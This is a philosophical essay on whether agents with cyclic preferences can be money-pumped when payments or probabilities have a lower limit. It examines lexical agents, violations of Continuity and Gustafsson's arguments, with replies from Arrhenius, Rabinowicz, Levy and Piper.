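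Mathematical facts can provide even smaller probabilities. The exploiter could choose a place in the decimal digits of π that the agent has never looked up, and ask it to pay a cent if the next N digits are all zeros, where N is Graham's number. An agent that treats the unknown digits as random has a credence below 1/N that it will have to pay. The exploiter would have to check only about 1.1 digits on average to find one that isn't zero, but nobody could confirm that all N digits are zero.

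This method works only on an agent that is uncertain about mathematics. Many theories of rational choice assume that ideal agents know every mathematical truth. Such an agent would already know whether it had to pay, so the exploiter would be offering it either a free swap or a guaranteed payment rather than a lottery.

Uncertainty about physics can also produce a very low credence. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that nothing limits the number of coin flips. It agrees to pay if a run of heads occurs whose probability, without a limit, is one over Graham's number. If it thinks a limit would make the run impossible, its credence that it will pay is one hundredth of one over Graham's number. A limit makes this credence zero only if the agent is certain that the limit exists.

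A credence as low as "one over Graham's number" is easy to write down but much harder for the agent to base a choice on, because the agent must also consider every other way accepting the offer could cost it a cent. For example, it may have misheard the terms, or the exploiter may take the money regardless. These possibilities cancel out only if the agent considers them equally likely whichever option it chooses. If it values A above B by only a cent divided by Graham's number, even a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ greater chance of dropping a cent while reaching for A would make it choose B.

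## Agents for whom no chance of paying is small enough

Even an agent with an extremely narrow margin would accept some chance of paying a cent, if anyone could offer a small enough one. But an agent has no margin at all if it gives money lexical priority over the items, which means that money always decides first and the items count only when money is exactly tied. This lexical agent follows two rules:

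1. Choose the option that leaves more money on average.
2. If the options leave exactly the same amount on average, follow the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

The agent's preference for A over B is a tie-breaker, like the earlier preference for a blue cup over a green one, except that this agent's tie-breakers form a cycle.

Suppose the agent has B and $10, and the exploiter offers A in return for a chance q of paying a cent. The agent would have $10 minus q cents on average if it accepted, and $10 if it refused. For any q above zero, refusing leaves it with more money on average, so the agent refuses under the first rule and never consults the second. This holds even if q is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and accepting would cost only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ cents on average. If q is zero, the agent takes A, but the exploiter can't collect anything.

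The fact that coins come in whole cents makes no difference, because the average payment in a lottery can be a fraction of a cent. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, discuss a lexical rule whose first consideration has only two values, such as 1 for life and 0 for death. Two outcomes can't differ slightly on that consideration, but two lotteries can, because their average values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Under this rule, an arbitrarily small difference in the averages outweighs everything else, which they find counterintuitive.

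The exploiter also fails against an agent with foresight. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent predicts that it will take B if it refuses to pay for A. It prefers having B and $10 to having A with any chance of paying, so it refuses and takes B for free.

The same reasoning covers every finite series of offers that the agent knows in advance. At its last choice, the agent takes an option that leaves it with the most money on average. The cycle affects only choices between options with equal average money. At each earlier choice, the agent predicts how much money each option would eventually leave it with on average, and again takes one with the most. It therefore follows a plan that leaves it with at least as much money on average as any other available plan. It could always refuse everything, so the offers can't lower its average. An exploiter who never hands over any money therefore has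 no chance of receiving any.

Lexical rules also arise outside attempts to escape money pumps. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond derives a lexical form of expected utility theory from axioms about consistent behaviour in decision trees. He allows non-Archimedean probabilities, which can be positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. But his axioms also imply that the agent's preferences form an ordering, which rules out cycles. His result therefore gives some support to the lexical agent's first rule but none to its second.

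Even those infinitely small probabilities would not help the exploiter, because if q is positive but infinitely small, $10 minus q cents is still less than $10.

### How it differs from an agent with a narrow margin

Unlike a lexical agent, the agent in *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* would accept a small enough chance of paying a dollar, if anyone could produce one. But the post adds that an agent should also be able to violate Continuity. The lexical agent does this, so payment lotteries can't exploit it, however small a chance physics allows.

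But if there is a probability floor q₀, the two kinds of agent respond to payment lotteries in the same way. Suppose the floor is 10⁻⁶⁴ and the smallest payment is one cent. The cheapest lottery then costs 10⁻⁶⁴ cents on average. An agent with a margin of 10⁻⁷⁰ cents for every preference in its cycle refuses every payment lottery and accepts every free swap, just as the lexical agent does.

Trading in bulk could distinguish the two agents. If the first agent's margins add up, it would accept the cheapest lottery to swap slightly more than a million Bs for the same number of As. The lexical agent would refuse no matter how many copies were traded, because its margin for each copy is zero.

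Another test offers each agent a choice between B with a 1/2 chance of having to pay a cent and A with a 1/2 + 10⁻⁸⁰ chance of having to pay a cent. The extra risk costs 10⁻⁸⁰ cents on average, so the agent with the narrow margin takes A and the lexical agent takes B. Both chances are far above the floor. But this test is impossible if every available probability is a multiple of q₀, because any two different probabilities would then differ by at least q₀.

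The post calls its agent "almost indistinguishable" from one that is indifferent between A, B and C. This also describes the lexical agent when trades cost something. But when choosing between A and B costs nothing, the lexical agent always takes A, while an indifferent agent could take either.

### Two ways of violating Continuity

The lexical agent violates Continuity in two ways. In each row below it has X ≻ Y ≻ Z, but the lotteries between X and Z are either all worse than Y or all better:

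| X | Y | Z | Lotteries between X and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and $10 | B and $10 | A and $9.99 | All worse than Y |
| B and $10.01 | A and $10 | B and $10 | All better than Y |

In the first row, the agent prefers X to Y because of the cycle and Y to Z because of the money. Every lottery between X and Z leaves the agent with less than $10 on average, so the agent prefers Y to all of them. In the second row, every such lottery leaves the agent with more than $10 on average, so the agent prefers all of them to Y.

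Gustafsson also considers violations in which the agent is indifferent between Y and some lottery between X and Z, or can't compare the two. Completeness rules out the cases where the agent can't compare them. Transitivity and Independence rule out indifference, because if such a lottery is as good as Y, raising the chance of X makes it better than Y and lowering that chance makes it worse. That leaves the two violations in the table, and he designs a pump for each.

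### The Lexi-Pessimist and Lexi-Optimist pumps

The Lexi-Pessimist Pump applies to someone who won't accept any risk of a bad outcome for a small gain, like the earlier person who refused any chance of losing $1,000. Suppose a man prefers one candy bar to two bars with any added risk of death, but would pay ten cents for a second bar. By Transitivity, he prefers two bars minus ten cents to two bars with any added risk of death. So if he has two bars and some added risk of death, he will pay ten cents to remove that risk, even if it is only one in 10¹⁰⁰.

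For the Lexi-Optimist Pump, Gustafsson assumes a counterpart of the payment premise, on which an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers X to some slightly improved version of Y. Suppose a woman prefers two bars to one, but prefers one bar with any chance of living to 150 in perfect health to two bars. Given the premise, she might still prefer two bars to one bar and ten cents. If so, by Transitivity, she prefers one bar with any chance of the long life to one bar and ten cents, so if she has the latter, she will give up the ten cents for that chance, however small.

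In both pumps, the exploiter keeps the payment fixed and reduces the chance that it makes any difference. As that chance approaches zero, the trade comes closer to paying for nothing.

The agent never quite pays for nothing, however, because the payment buys a small chance of a better result. Gustafsson's usual principle forbids ending up with X−, a souring of X, when the agent could have kept X by refusing every offer. Here the agent gets something slightly different from X−, so Gustafsson also needs the Principle of Limit Unexploitability. It applies to an agent who knows the whole series of offers, could keep X by refusing them all, and prefers X to X−, which is worse by a fixed amount. According to the principle, such an agent does not follow a plan whose result is "arbitrarily likely" to be X−.

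The probability in any one trade is a definite number, so no single trade is arbitrarily likely to have a particular result. The principle therefore makes most sense as a judgement about a pattern of choices. Paying ten cents to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of death is not obviously irrational, but Gustafsson objects to a pattern of paying the same ten cents no matter how small the risk gets.

### Why Gustafsson needs the extra principle

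A rule that he calls Stochastic Leximin shows why his usual principle is not enough. An agent following this rule chooses the option with the smaller chance of the worst outcome. If those chances are equal, it compares the chances of the second-worst outcome, and so on. (As printed, his definition favours the greater chance at the first difference. This must be a slip, since it would rank a certain bad outcome above a certain good one.)

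Suppose the possible outcomes are $0, $1 and $2. The agent prefers $1 for certain to any lottery between $2 and $0, because every such lottery has a greater chance of $0. It therefore violates Continuity. But if its preferences among outcomes are complete and transitive, its preferences among lotteries satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence. Gustafsson, citing Kacper Kowalczyk's unpublished *Pumping Discontinuity* (2020), reports that no money pump can force a sure loss on this agent.

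The reason is roughly that Independence keeps the agent's later choices in line with its present preferences. Suppose it prefers a plan that requires a particular choice if a coin lands heads. When the coin lands heads, the agent still prefers that choice, because the branch for tails doesn't affect the comparison. In a finite series of offers, it can therefore carry out a plan that it likes at least as much as any other, so it never ends up with X− for certain when it could have had X.

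Any argument against every violation of Continuity has to apply to some agents whom nobody can force into a sure loss, which is why Gustafsson's argument is only "almost" a money-pump argument. Suppose someone who follows Stochastic Leximin holds $2 with a tiny risk of getting $0. They would trade this for a certain $1.50, however small the risk was. This violates Limit Unexploitability, but they aren't paying for nothing, because the trade removes the risk of getting $0.

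Gustafsson considers the objection that such behaviour may be reasonable if the agent values one outcome infinitely more than another. He replies that the agent should then pay any finite amount for an arbitrarily small increase in the chance of the better outcome, which seems fanatical. But he concedes in a note that infinite differences may be exactly what would justify this behaviour. He concludes that his argument seems compelling for agents whose preferences contain no rationally permissible infinite differences.

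This qualification matters for the lexical agent because, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out, lexical priority works somewhat like an infinite difference in value. Any amount of money, however small, is worth more to this agent than having A rather than B. We could equally say that money has ordinary value for the agent and that the difference in value between A and B is infinitely small.

### Why the pumps miss the lexical agent

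The lexical agent prefers A and $10 to B and $10. To use the Lexi-Pessimist Pump on it, the arguer needs a souring A− such that A ≻ A− ≻ B. No payment in money produces one, because the agent ranks A with any amount below $10, even $9.99, below B and $10. This step relies on the payment premise, which the agent violates, so the exploiter cannot find the fixed amount that the pump needs.

The Lexi-Optimist Pump fails in the same way. The agent prefers A and $10 to B and $10, but any extra money added to B makes it the better option. The arguer therefore can't find a slightly improved B that is still worse than A and $10.

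The pumps also assume Transitivity, which the lexical agent violates. Gustafsson has already defended Transitivity with earlier money pumps, but those also require the agent to pay. The lexical agent would not, so the defence of Transitivity is no more effective against it than the argument for Continuity.

The agent also does not pay a fixed amount of money for an arbitrarily small chance. Suppose it faces a chance r of losing $1,000. It would pay less than r × $1,000 to remove the risk, so it would pay ten cents only if r were above 1 in 10,000. For a one-in-a-billion risk, it would pay less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. When dealing with money, the agent maximises expected value and does nothing that Limit Unexploitability forbids.

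The lexical agent's fault, if it has one, is that it would give up A to avoid even the smallest chance of losing a cent. People who accept Continuity often say that it can be reasonable to take an extremely small risk, such as one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, for a small gain. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that this doesn't settle whether rationality requires Continuity. To show that it does, one would have to show that refusing the risk is unreasonable.

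They also discuss a challenge based on repetition. Someone who always refuses to take tiny risks for small gains may eventually miss a very large total gain, even though the total risk would have been tiny. They suggest replying that a single refusal can be reasonable even if refusing as a general policy would not be. The lexical agent doesn't need this reply. If it takes B instead of A on a thousand mornings to avoid a chance of paying, it misses a thousand tie-breakers, which together are still worth less to it than any amount of money.

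### Can smaller steps restore Continuity?

A defense of Continuity that starts with cases in which nothing very bad can happen may not extend to cases in which something very bad can. The philosopher Larry Temkin describes a series of yearly incomes that starts above $1 million and falls to zero a dollar at a time. It seems reasonable to accept some risk of losing a dollar for a large enough chance of gaining one. But Temkin thinks many people with high incomes would refuse any risk of losing everything for one more dollar.

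Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that small steps of this kind can add up. Take five outcomes, from a, the best, to e, the worst, and assume that each intermediate outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between its two neighbours:

- b is as good as a lottery between a and c.
- c is as good as a lottery between b and d.
- d is as good as a lottery between c and e.

We can replace d in the second lottery with the lottery between c and e, and then replace c in the first lottery with the resulting lottery. If replacing a prize with an equally good one never changes the value of a lottery, and being equally good is transitive, then b is as good as a compound lottery that includes e. If the chances of the worse prize in the three lotteries are 10%, 20% and 30%, the chance of e is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.6%. In a longer series of lotteries, the worst prize can be a disaster.

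The replacement principle is close to Independence, which some philosophers reject. Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, shows that a weaker-looking assumption about trade-offs can establish much of what that principle does. Suppose a lottery offers a better outcome and a worse one. He assumes that one can compensate for making the worse outcome slightly worse by making it less likely. Repeating this change leads from an easy case to a lottery with the worst outcome in the series. If one can similarly compensate for improvements in the better outcome, full Continuity follows.

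The lexical agent can accept all of this when it has the same item in every outcome, because it then ranks lotteries by their average money. It would risk an income of zero for an extra dollar if the odds were good enough. But it rejects the starting assumption once the items vary. The outcomes A and $10, B and $10, and A and $9.99 differ only by a cent and by which item the agent has, and the agent violates Continuity even in this easy case.

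A violation in such an easy case is harder to excuse than a refusal to risk death. Stefánsson's examples of plausible violations involve catastrophes, and losing a cent is not a catastrophe. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject continuity even for easy cases, because a small step may cross an important border. For example, someone with a satisfactory life may refuse any risk of an unsatisfactory one, even if the difference between the two is small. Losing a cent normally crosses no such border. The lexical agent has to argue instead that A is hardly better than B at all, which brings back the dispute over whether a preference can be a mere tie-breaker.

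### Charging in something that breaks ties

The exploiter can still look for a souring that doesn't affect the agent's money. Suppose A, B and C are hot drinks, and the agent also prefers a hotter drink when the amount of money is the same. The agent would accept a drink up to three degrees cooler to have A rather than B.

The exploiter runs the Upfront Money Pump but charges one degree of temperature instead of a cent. The first offer is to keep A but let it cool by one degree. The later offers are B and then C, both hot and free. The agent predicts that it would end up with B if it refused the first offer. Both outcomes leave it with the same amount of money, and it prefers the cooler A to a hot B, so it accepts. It could have kept A hot by refusing every offer. This pump needs no lottery, because the agent satisfies the payment premise within the tie-breaking stage.

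This agent also violates Limit Unexploitability. Suppose the exploiter offers it a chance r of winning a cent if it lets its drink cool by one degree. Any positive r gives it more money on average, so it accepts the offer whether the chance is one in a billion or one in 10¹⁰⁰.

The exploiter has to make sure that the charge costs the agent no money at all. If the cooler drink sells for less, or if waiting for it to cool reduces the agent's average earnings by a billionth of a cent, the agent refuses. A second of useful work is also an awkward charge, because giving it to the exploiter would cost the agent money if the agent could sell it to someone else.

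The drink itself might serve as the payment. Suppose the agent can't sell any of the drinks, but would rather have one than none if it has the same amount of money either way. The exploiter can offer to let it keep A, but with a chance r that it must give the drink up for nothing. If the agent weighs this risk in the usual way, it prefers the risky A to B when r is small enough. The exploiter can then use small probabilities again, even though the agent refuses any chance of losing a cent.

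A defender of the agent can change its rules again. The agent could first compare its chances of having any drink, then temperature, and only then which drink it has. The exploiter may then find something else that the agent cares about, and the defender can move that ahead of the cycle too. Eventually, the cycle affects the agent's choices only when everything else it cares about is exactly tied.

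The agent then prefers no soured version of A to B, because anything that makes A worse in another respect breaks the tie, and the agent chooses B before consulting the cycle. A lottery over such losses has the same effect if the agent compares averages at each stage. This agent has to be unusual in all its concerns, whereas the original lexical agent was unusual only in how it treated money. But its rules are still consistent enough to follow, and an exploiter can only make it trade one of the three items for another.

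### What a probability floor does to Continuity

The lexical agent violates Continuity even if every probability is available. If probabilities below some positive minimum are unavailable, an ordinary expected-utility maximiser can appear to violate it too.

Suppose a maximiser assigns utility 1 + d to A, 1 to B and 0 to C, where d is positive. (The three items are now ranked A ≻ B ≻ C, without a cycle.) A lottery with a chance r of C, and A otherwise, has an expected utility of

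(1 − r)(1 + d).

This is greater than 1, the utility of B, if r is less than d/(1 + d). If every probability is available, the maximiser therefore prefers some lottery to B, as Continuity requires. But if the smallest positive probability is q₀, the best available lottery has an expected utility of (1 − q₀)(1 + d). The maximiser prefers B to every available lottery between A and C when

d < q₀/(1 − q₀).

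For example, suppose q₀ is 1/1,000 and d is 0.0005, which is below the limit of 1/999, or about 0.001. The best available lottery has an expected utility of 0.999 × 1.0005, or about 0.9995, so the maximiser chooses B. If someone could offer a 1/10,000 chance of C instead, the expected utility would be about 1.0004, and the maximiser would choose the lottery.

The opposite violation can occur when B is only slightly better than C. Suppose the utilities of A, B and C are 1, d and 0. Every available lottery between A and C gives A a probability of at least q₀, so its expected utility is at least q₀. If d is smaller than q₀, the maximiser prefers all of these lotteries to B, as would someone who prefers any chance of A, however small, to B.

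Whether this matters in ordinary life depends on how high the floor is. Suppose someone values a second candy bar at $1 and avoiding death at $10 million, so that d is one in 10 million. If the floor were above about one in 10 million, they would refuse every available risk of death for the second bar. With a floor of 10⁻⁶⁴, the highest that Palmer's theory of quantum mechanics suggests, they would accept some available risk. But a floor could also come from the way a person thinks. For someone who considers chances only in whole percentages, q₀ is 1/100, and the limit on d is 1/99.

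A floor has a greater effect on the version of Continuity that Stefánsson uses, which requires a lottery exactly as good as B. Suppose the utilities of A, B and C are 1.2, 1 and 0, and all probabilities are whole percentages. A lottery between A and C is better than B if the chance of C is 16%, with an expected utility of 1.008, and worse if the chance is 17%, with an expected utility of 0.996. Exact indifference requires a chance of 1/6, which isn't available. Stefánsson's assumption about trade-offs also requires exact compensation, and he supports it partly on the grounds that probabilities are fine-grained.

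If Continuity covers only available lotteries, some agents that maximise expected utility perfectly violate it, even though their preferences haven't changed, only the offers anyone can make them. Limit Unexploitability gives no reason to call these agents irrational, because with a floor on the available probabilities the exploiter can't keep reducing the chance that a payment makes a difference. Gustafsson can avoid this result by applying Continuity to all possible lotteries, including those that no physical device could produce. The maximiser satisfies this unrestricted axiom, since it would accept the 1/10,000 chance of C if it were on offer. The lexical agent still violates it, since it would refuse the corresponding lottery at every probability.

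## What a pump shows if the payment cannot be collected

Suppose an agent has the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, but even its widest margin is too narrow for any payment or payment lottery that someone could actually offer. Nobody will ever pump it. Mongin divides a money-pump argument into two steps, one from cyclic preferences to exploitation and one from exploitation to irrationality, and adds that both are in dispute. For this agent the first step fails in practice. Whether its preferences are still irrational depends on what the exploitation is evidence of. There are three ways to understand it:

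- It is a warning that people with cyclic preferences will lose money.
- It is a test that rational preferences have to pass in every possible situation.
- It is an illustration of a defect that the preferences have whether or not anyone pays.

### A warning of real losses

*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) treats Dutch book and money-pump arguments as reasoning that judges beliefs or preferences by the choices they lead to, and concludes that such reasoning fails. If the bad result is a loss of money, an agent that never pays avoids it.

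But a smallest payment makes little difference to this warning, because an agent with narrow margins could not lose much even without one. Suppose money is perfectly divisible and the agent's widest margin is 0.001 cents. An exploiter who ran the Upfront Money Pump on it a thousand times a day would earn less than a cent a day. Charging it a dollar at once, through a chain of rising prices, would take more than 100,000 offers. If money came only in whole cents, the agent would lose nothing instead of almost nothing.

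Real people don't seem to lose much either. Gustafsson cites work by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig for the finding that people do not let themselves be pumped continuously. This doesn't trouble him, because someone who changes their preferences to avoid paying has learned the lesson of the argument. He would worry more if otherwise rational people kept their preferences and went on paying. The agent with narrow margins differs from both, since it keeps its preferences and pays nothing.

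Gustafsson is not trying to show that acyclic preferences are useful, or that cyclic ones are likely to have bad effects. He can therefore set aside the philosopher Derek Parfit's objection that cyclic preferences may also have good effects. For the same reason, it doesn't matter to his argument if the agent thinks it will probably never meet an exploiter.

### A test in a possible situation

Gustafsson requires only that the agent would pay in some possible situation. He generalizes from that situation using the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability: if an agent with certain preferences must violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then rationality rules out those preferences in all possible situations.

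A smallest payment affects this test much more sharply than it affects the warning. An agent fails if its widest margin is slightly above the smallest available loss, but would pass if that margin were slightly below it, even though the losses in the two cases differ negligibly. If only available offers count, that difference decides whether cyclic preferences are rational.

Rabinowicz doubts that failing the test proves irrationality. He suggests that rationality in action is a requirement on each choice rather than on a whole series of choices. In the Upfront Money Pump, paying at the first offer is sensible given what the agent expects to do later, so on this view no single choice is irrational.

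The philosopher Brian Hedden compares the pumped agent to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players both defect, even though both would do better if both cooperated. If this doesn't make the players irrational, perhaps an agent's earlier and later selves can also fail to cooperate without being irrational. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma arises only because the players have different preferences. The pumped agent has the same preferences throughout, and its later selves know what the earlier ones did, so it should be able to coordinate with itself.

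The test also requires the pump to be possible. Gustafsson lists this as a separate premise and calls it "substantial", because some outcomes may not be able to occur in the order a pump needs.

In John Broome's example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He explains that staying at home seems cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. Staying at home when the alternative is Rome and staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering are therefore different options for him, and his preferences so far contain no cycle. Suppose he also prefers mountaineering to the first of these options, staying at home when Rome is the only alternative. This completes a cycle, but nobody could offer him that choice, because if mountaineering is available, Rome is not the only alternative.

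Gustafsson replies that Maurice may reasonably care about being a coward, but not merely about which alternatives he has. The option is really staying at home without being a coward, and Maurice could face a choice between that and mountaineering. Gustafsson relies on the principle that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them.

His other example is from population ethics. Many people prefer a large population with very good lives (A) to an even larger one whose lives are all barely worth living (Z). They prefer Z to a population in which the people in A live alongside many others whose lives are slightly worse than those in Z (A+). But they also prefer A+ to A, because A+ only adds lives worth living, so their preferences are cyclic. If each person could have come into existence only through the exact causal history that produced them,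 however, the exploiter could not offer the same extra people at more than one point in a series of offers, because different routes through the series would involve different histories. Gustafsson rejects this view of persons because he thinks it is no more plausible than the view that each person could die only in the way they actually will.

In both examples, the pump may fail for logical or metaphysical reasons. A probability floor would be a different kind of obstacle, because one can describe a lottery with a probability below the floor without contradiction.

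### Offers that no physical process could make

It helps to distinguish three kinds of unavailable offer:

| Offer | Do the laws of physics allow it? | Is its description coherent? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying half a cent, where coins come in whole cents | Yes | Yes |
| A 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of paying a cent, if physics has a floor of 10⁻¹²² | No | Yes |
| Mountaineering, or staying at home when the only alternative is Rome | No | No |

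Gustafsson's test clearly covers the half cent, since someone could mint the coin, and clearly excludes the contradictory choice. It is harder to tell whether it covers the 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance. His remark that sourings exist only as possibilities doesn't settle this, because we still need to know which possibilities count. His suggestion to replace "there is" in the payment premise with a form of "some" that doesn't imply existence doesn't settle it either.

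One reason to count the offer is his assumption that rationality does not depend on luck. Suppose two agents have exactly the same preferences, but only the first lives in a universe with a probability floor. An exploiter can pump only the second. If that made only the second irrational, whether each agent is rational would depend on a constant of nature that neither can influence.

A critic could answer that this is not luck in the ordinary sense. Luck usually separates people who live under the same laws, such as a driver who hits a child and an equally careless one who doesn't, whereas a probability floor would be the same for everyone. But the critic would then have to accept that agents with margins just below the smallest expected payment a lottery could require count as rational, while those with margins just above it do not.

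Gustafsson's view of preferences gives another reason to count a pump whose payment cannot be collected. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two prospects in a certain way if one were to compare them. An agent can compare B with A plus a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of paying a cent, without anyone running the lottery. How it would rank them is part of its preferences, and the imagined exploiter only shows the consequences.

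Gustafsson is also willing to discuss physically impossible situations that threaten his own argument. Critics have proposed an infinite money pump against someone who prefers more money. The person holds A, and the exploiter offers to add a dollar, then another, and so on without end. The person can stop at any point and keep the money. Each offer looks good, but if they accept every one, they have to return all the added money and make an additional payment, so they end up paying for A. If this shows that money-pump arguments condemn even a preference for more money, the arguments prove too much.

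Gustafsson argues that an agent with foresight would not be required to accept all of the infinitely many offers. He could have replied instead that nobody has time to make that many offers or enough money to back them. If the agent were required to accept them all, it would predict at the first offer that it would accept all the later ones. Accepting the first offer would therefore lead to a loss, while refusing would leave the agent with A. Accepting would then be irrational, which contradicts the assumption that it was required. To show that accepting them all is not even permitted, Gustafsson adds a more cautious rule, which forbids an option that could rationally lead to something worse than anything the alternative could rationally lead to.

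The infinite pump and Gustafsson's lottery are both coherent but physically impossible, so someone who uses the pump against him can't object that physics forbids the lottery. Likewise, if Gustafsson counts the lottery, he has to deal with the infinite pump and anything else of its kind.

A drawback of the wider sense of "possible" is that every situation it adds is another in which sensible preferences might fail the test. In the infinite pump, an agent that wants more money forgoes some whichever offer it stops at. Gustafsson avoids condemning this agent by holding that giving an exploiter something for nothing is a fault but missing a benefit is not. He only sketches when the agent should stop. He thinks it should keep A, because any later stopping point would be arbitrary and the agent would no longer care about that point once it got there.

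Another worry is that the agent's preferences might not carry over to a universe with different laws, because a cup of tea there might count as a different outcome from a cup of tea here. But by the principle Gustafsson applies to Maurice, the two cups are the same outcome if rationality requires indifference between them, and it is hard to see why someone choosing a drink should care whether a chance of 10⁻²⁰⁰ exists. The agent wouldn't have to be deceived either, since it would know the laws of that universe and therefore what it was being offered.

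Ultrafinitism poses a deeper challenge because it casts doubt on whether the offer is coherent. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* concludes that extremely small numbers are not physically meaningful. If this means only that nothing physical has that size, the imagined lottery is still coherent. If such numbers have no meaning at all, then the agent cannot have a margin of one cent divided by Graham's number either. It would prefer A to B without being willing to accept any meaningful loss. It would then violate both the payment premise and its stochastic version, and Gustafsson could call it irrational without building a pump. The remaining dispute would be whether a preference can be a mere tie-breaker.

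A physical limit protects an agent from exploiters, but it shields the agent's preferences from Gustafsson's test only if "possible" means "physically possible". His own arguments fit the wider meaning better, though the narrower one can still be defended on the view that rationality concerns only physically possible choices.

### Arguments that need no payment

One participant in *a confusion about preference orderings* points out that some defenders of money-pump arguments treat the possibility of exploitation as a sign of an underlying inconsistency, and don't care much whether anyone is actually exploited. If the inconsistency is already there, we should be able to show it without any payment.

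Gustafsson tried to do this in a 2013 article. As Levy explains, the department head now offers Mr. S. all three contracts at once, and whichever one he takes, he prefers another. Gustafsson credits the economist Gordon Tullock with an argument of this kind in 1964. The size of the margins doesn't matter, because an agent that prefers C to A by 10⁻⁷⁰ cents still prefers C to A.

The argument assumes that a rational choice is one to which the agent prefers no other available option. With finitely many options, an agent without cyclic preferences can always make such a choice. It can start with any option and keep moving to one it prefers. Because its preferences contain no cycle, it never returns to an option it has left, so it eventually reaches one with no preferred alternative.

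With infinitely many options, even someone with sensible preferences can be forced to miss a sure benefit. If they may name any number of dollars to receive, they will always prefer a larger number to the one they name. Gustafsson accepts in his 2022 book that such a person misses a sure benefit without being exploited. The payment-free argument therefore has to be limited to choices among finitely many options.

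The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* (2014), agrees with Gustafsson that Mr. S.'s financial loss is not what makes him irrational. But she argues that a single choice cannot reveal a cycle. If Mr. S. chooses once from all three contracts, the one he takes is his most preferred. Even if he had to choose a complete ranking, each of the six possible rankings would be transitive. His choices could be inconsistent only if he made several at different times.

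Piper's objection depends on the theory of revealed preference, which holds that choices reveal preferences. Piper attributes this theory to Davidson and colleagues, and says that anyone who rejects it must explain in another way how Mr. S. could prefer an option he has never chosen. Gustafsson's later account of preferences as dispositions does this. Mr. S. can be disposed to rank C above A, A above B and B above C simultaneously, before he chooses anything. The objection therefore fails against that account. Even if one accepts the objection, the agent with narrow margins can reveal its cycle in three free choices on three different days, so the missing payment still makes no difference.

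Levy's objection is harder to answer. He points out that the argument applies preferences between pairs of options to a choice among three, where the agent's preferences may differ. Maurice, for example, can happily choose Rome when all three holidays are available, because it seems cultured rather than cowardly. Gustafsson had replied that whichever option the agent chooses, it would prefer another. Levy answers that forcing someone to choose guarantees that they choose something, but doesn't show what they prefer when three options are available.

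Maurice's options could be described more finely so that his preferences contain no cycle, but Levy thinks his own objection also covers agents for whom this is not possible. Suppose an agent has to treat C as the same option whether the alternative is A or B. Levy argues that it might still regard C differently when A and B are both available. It could then choose A without preferring anything else on the menu. Or it could pick at random.

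The payment-free argument therefore has an extra premise, but the premise is plausible in simple cases. If rationality requires the agent to ignore whether the alternative to C was A or B, it is hard to see why it should matter that both are available. If a cup of cocoa is the same drink next to tea as next to coffee, it is presumably the same drink next to both. Picking at random doesn't help much either, because whatever the agent picks, it would still prefer another drink in a direct comparison.

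The Uncovered-Choice Rule, which Gustafsson takes from the political scientist Thomas Schwartz, is a more permissive rule for choosing from three or more options. It rules out an option only if some other available option is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. C is preferred to A, but A is preferred to B and C is not, so the rule allows A. For the same reason, it allows B and C. If A− is also available, the rule excludes it, because A is preferred to A− and to everything A− is preferred to. A cyclic agent that follows this rule may therefore choose A, B or C, but may not pay to get back what it already had.

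A defender of cyclic preferences can object more directly that the argument begs the question. For every option in a cycle, the agent prefers some other option. Anyone who thinks a cycle can be rational must therefore already deny that choosing an option is always irrational when the agent prefers another, so using that principle against them assumes what they dispute. The argument also assumes that a rational agent never faces a choice in which every option is wrong.

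I think this objection succeeds against the payment-free argument, at least when that argument is meant to persuade someone who isn't already convinced. It is less effective against a pump with a payment, because A− is worse than A in one respect and otherwise the same. Both sides can agree that it is foolish to pay for A when one could have kept it for free, whatever they think about cycles. Without a payment, the arguer can still say that the agent's preferences are defective, but no longer has a comparison that is independent of the disputed principle.

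The exploiter can still lead the agent to an option it likes less. The two free offers in the Upfront Money Pump, B and then C, are enough to make the agent give up A for B. But B is not a souring of A, so this doesn't violate Gustafsson's principle against paying for what one could have kept for free. A critic of cyclic preferences would have to claim that ending up with a less preferred option is irrational, and defenders of such preferences deny something close to that.

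### Is the agent as good as indifferent?

*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* notes that the agent resembles one that is indifferent between A, B and C, and draws the more modest conclusion that "you can violate any axioms, but only when it doesn't matter".

For choices that involve available payments, this is correct. Suppose the smallest payment is one cent, no lotteries are available, and the cyclic agent's margins are all below one cent. If someone adds a cent to B, the cyclic agent takes B and the cent rather than A, as an indifferent agent would. If someone adds a cent to A, both agents take A. They can differ only when neither option has a cent added. An indifferent agent may then take either option, so it could make any choice the cyclic agent makes.

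A later comment in the same discussion gives two differences between an agent with cyclic preferences and an indifferent one. The agent with cyclic preferences picks A over B every time, and if trading is free, it will gladly swap its way round the cycle any number of times. An observer could easily test the first difference. An indifferent agent that chose by tossing a coin would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking A over B ten times in a row. An indifferent agent might instead have a habit of taking A. But if an agent reliably takes A over B, B over C and C over A, wherever the items are placed, a cyclic preference is a better explanation than an elaborate habit.

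The second difference assumes that trading is free, an idealisation the commenter acknowledges by setting aside "the inherent costs of trading". A real swap takes some time and effort. An agent with a margin of 10⁻⁷⁰ cents would refuse any swap whose time and effort it valued at more than that, so it would never go around the cycle in practice. Someone who ignores this time and effort because it is tiny can hardly insist that tiny payments are physically impossible. An agent can circle forever without paying only if trades can be perfectly free but payments cannot be arbitrarily small. The first difference doesn't have this problem, because reaching for A can take exactly as much effort as reaching for B.

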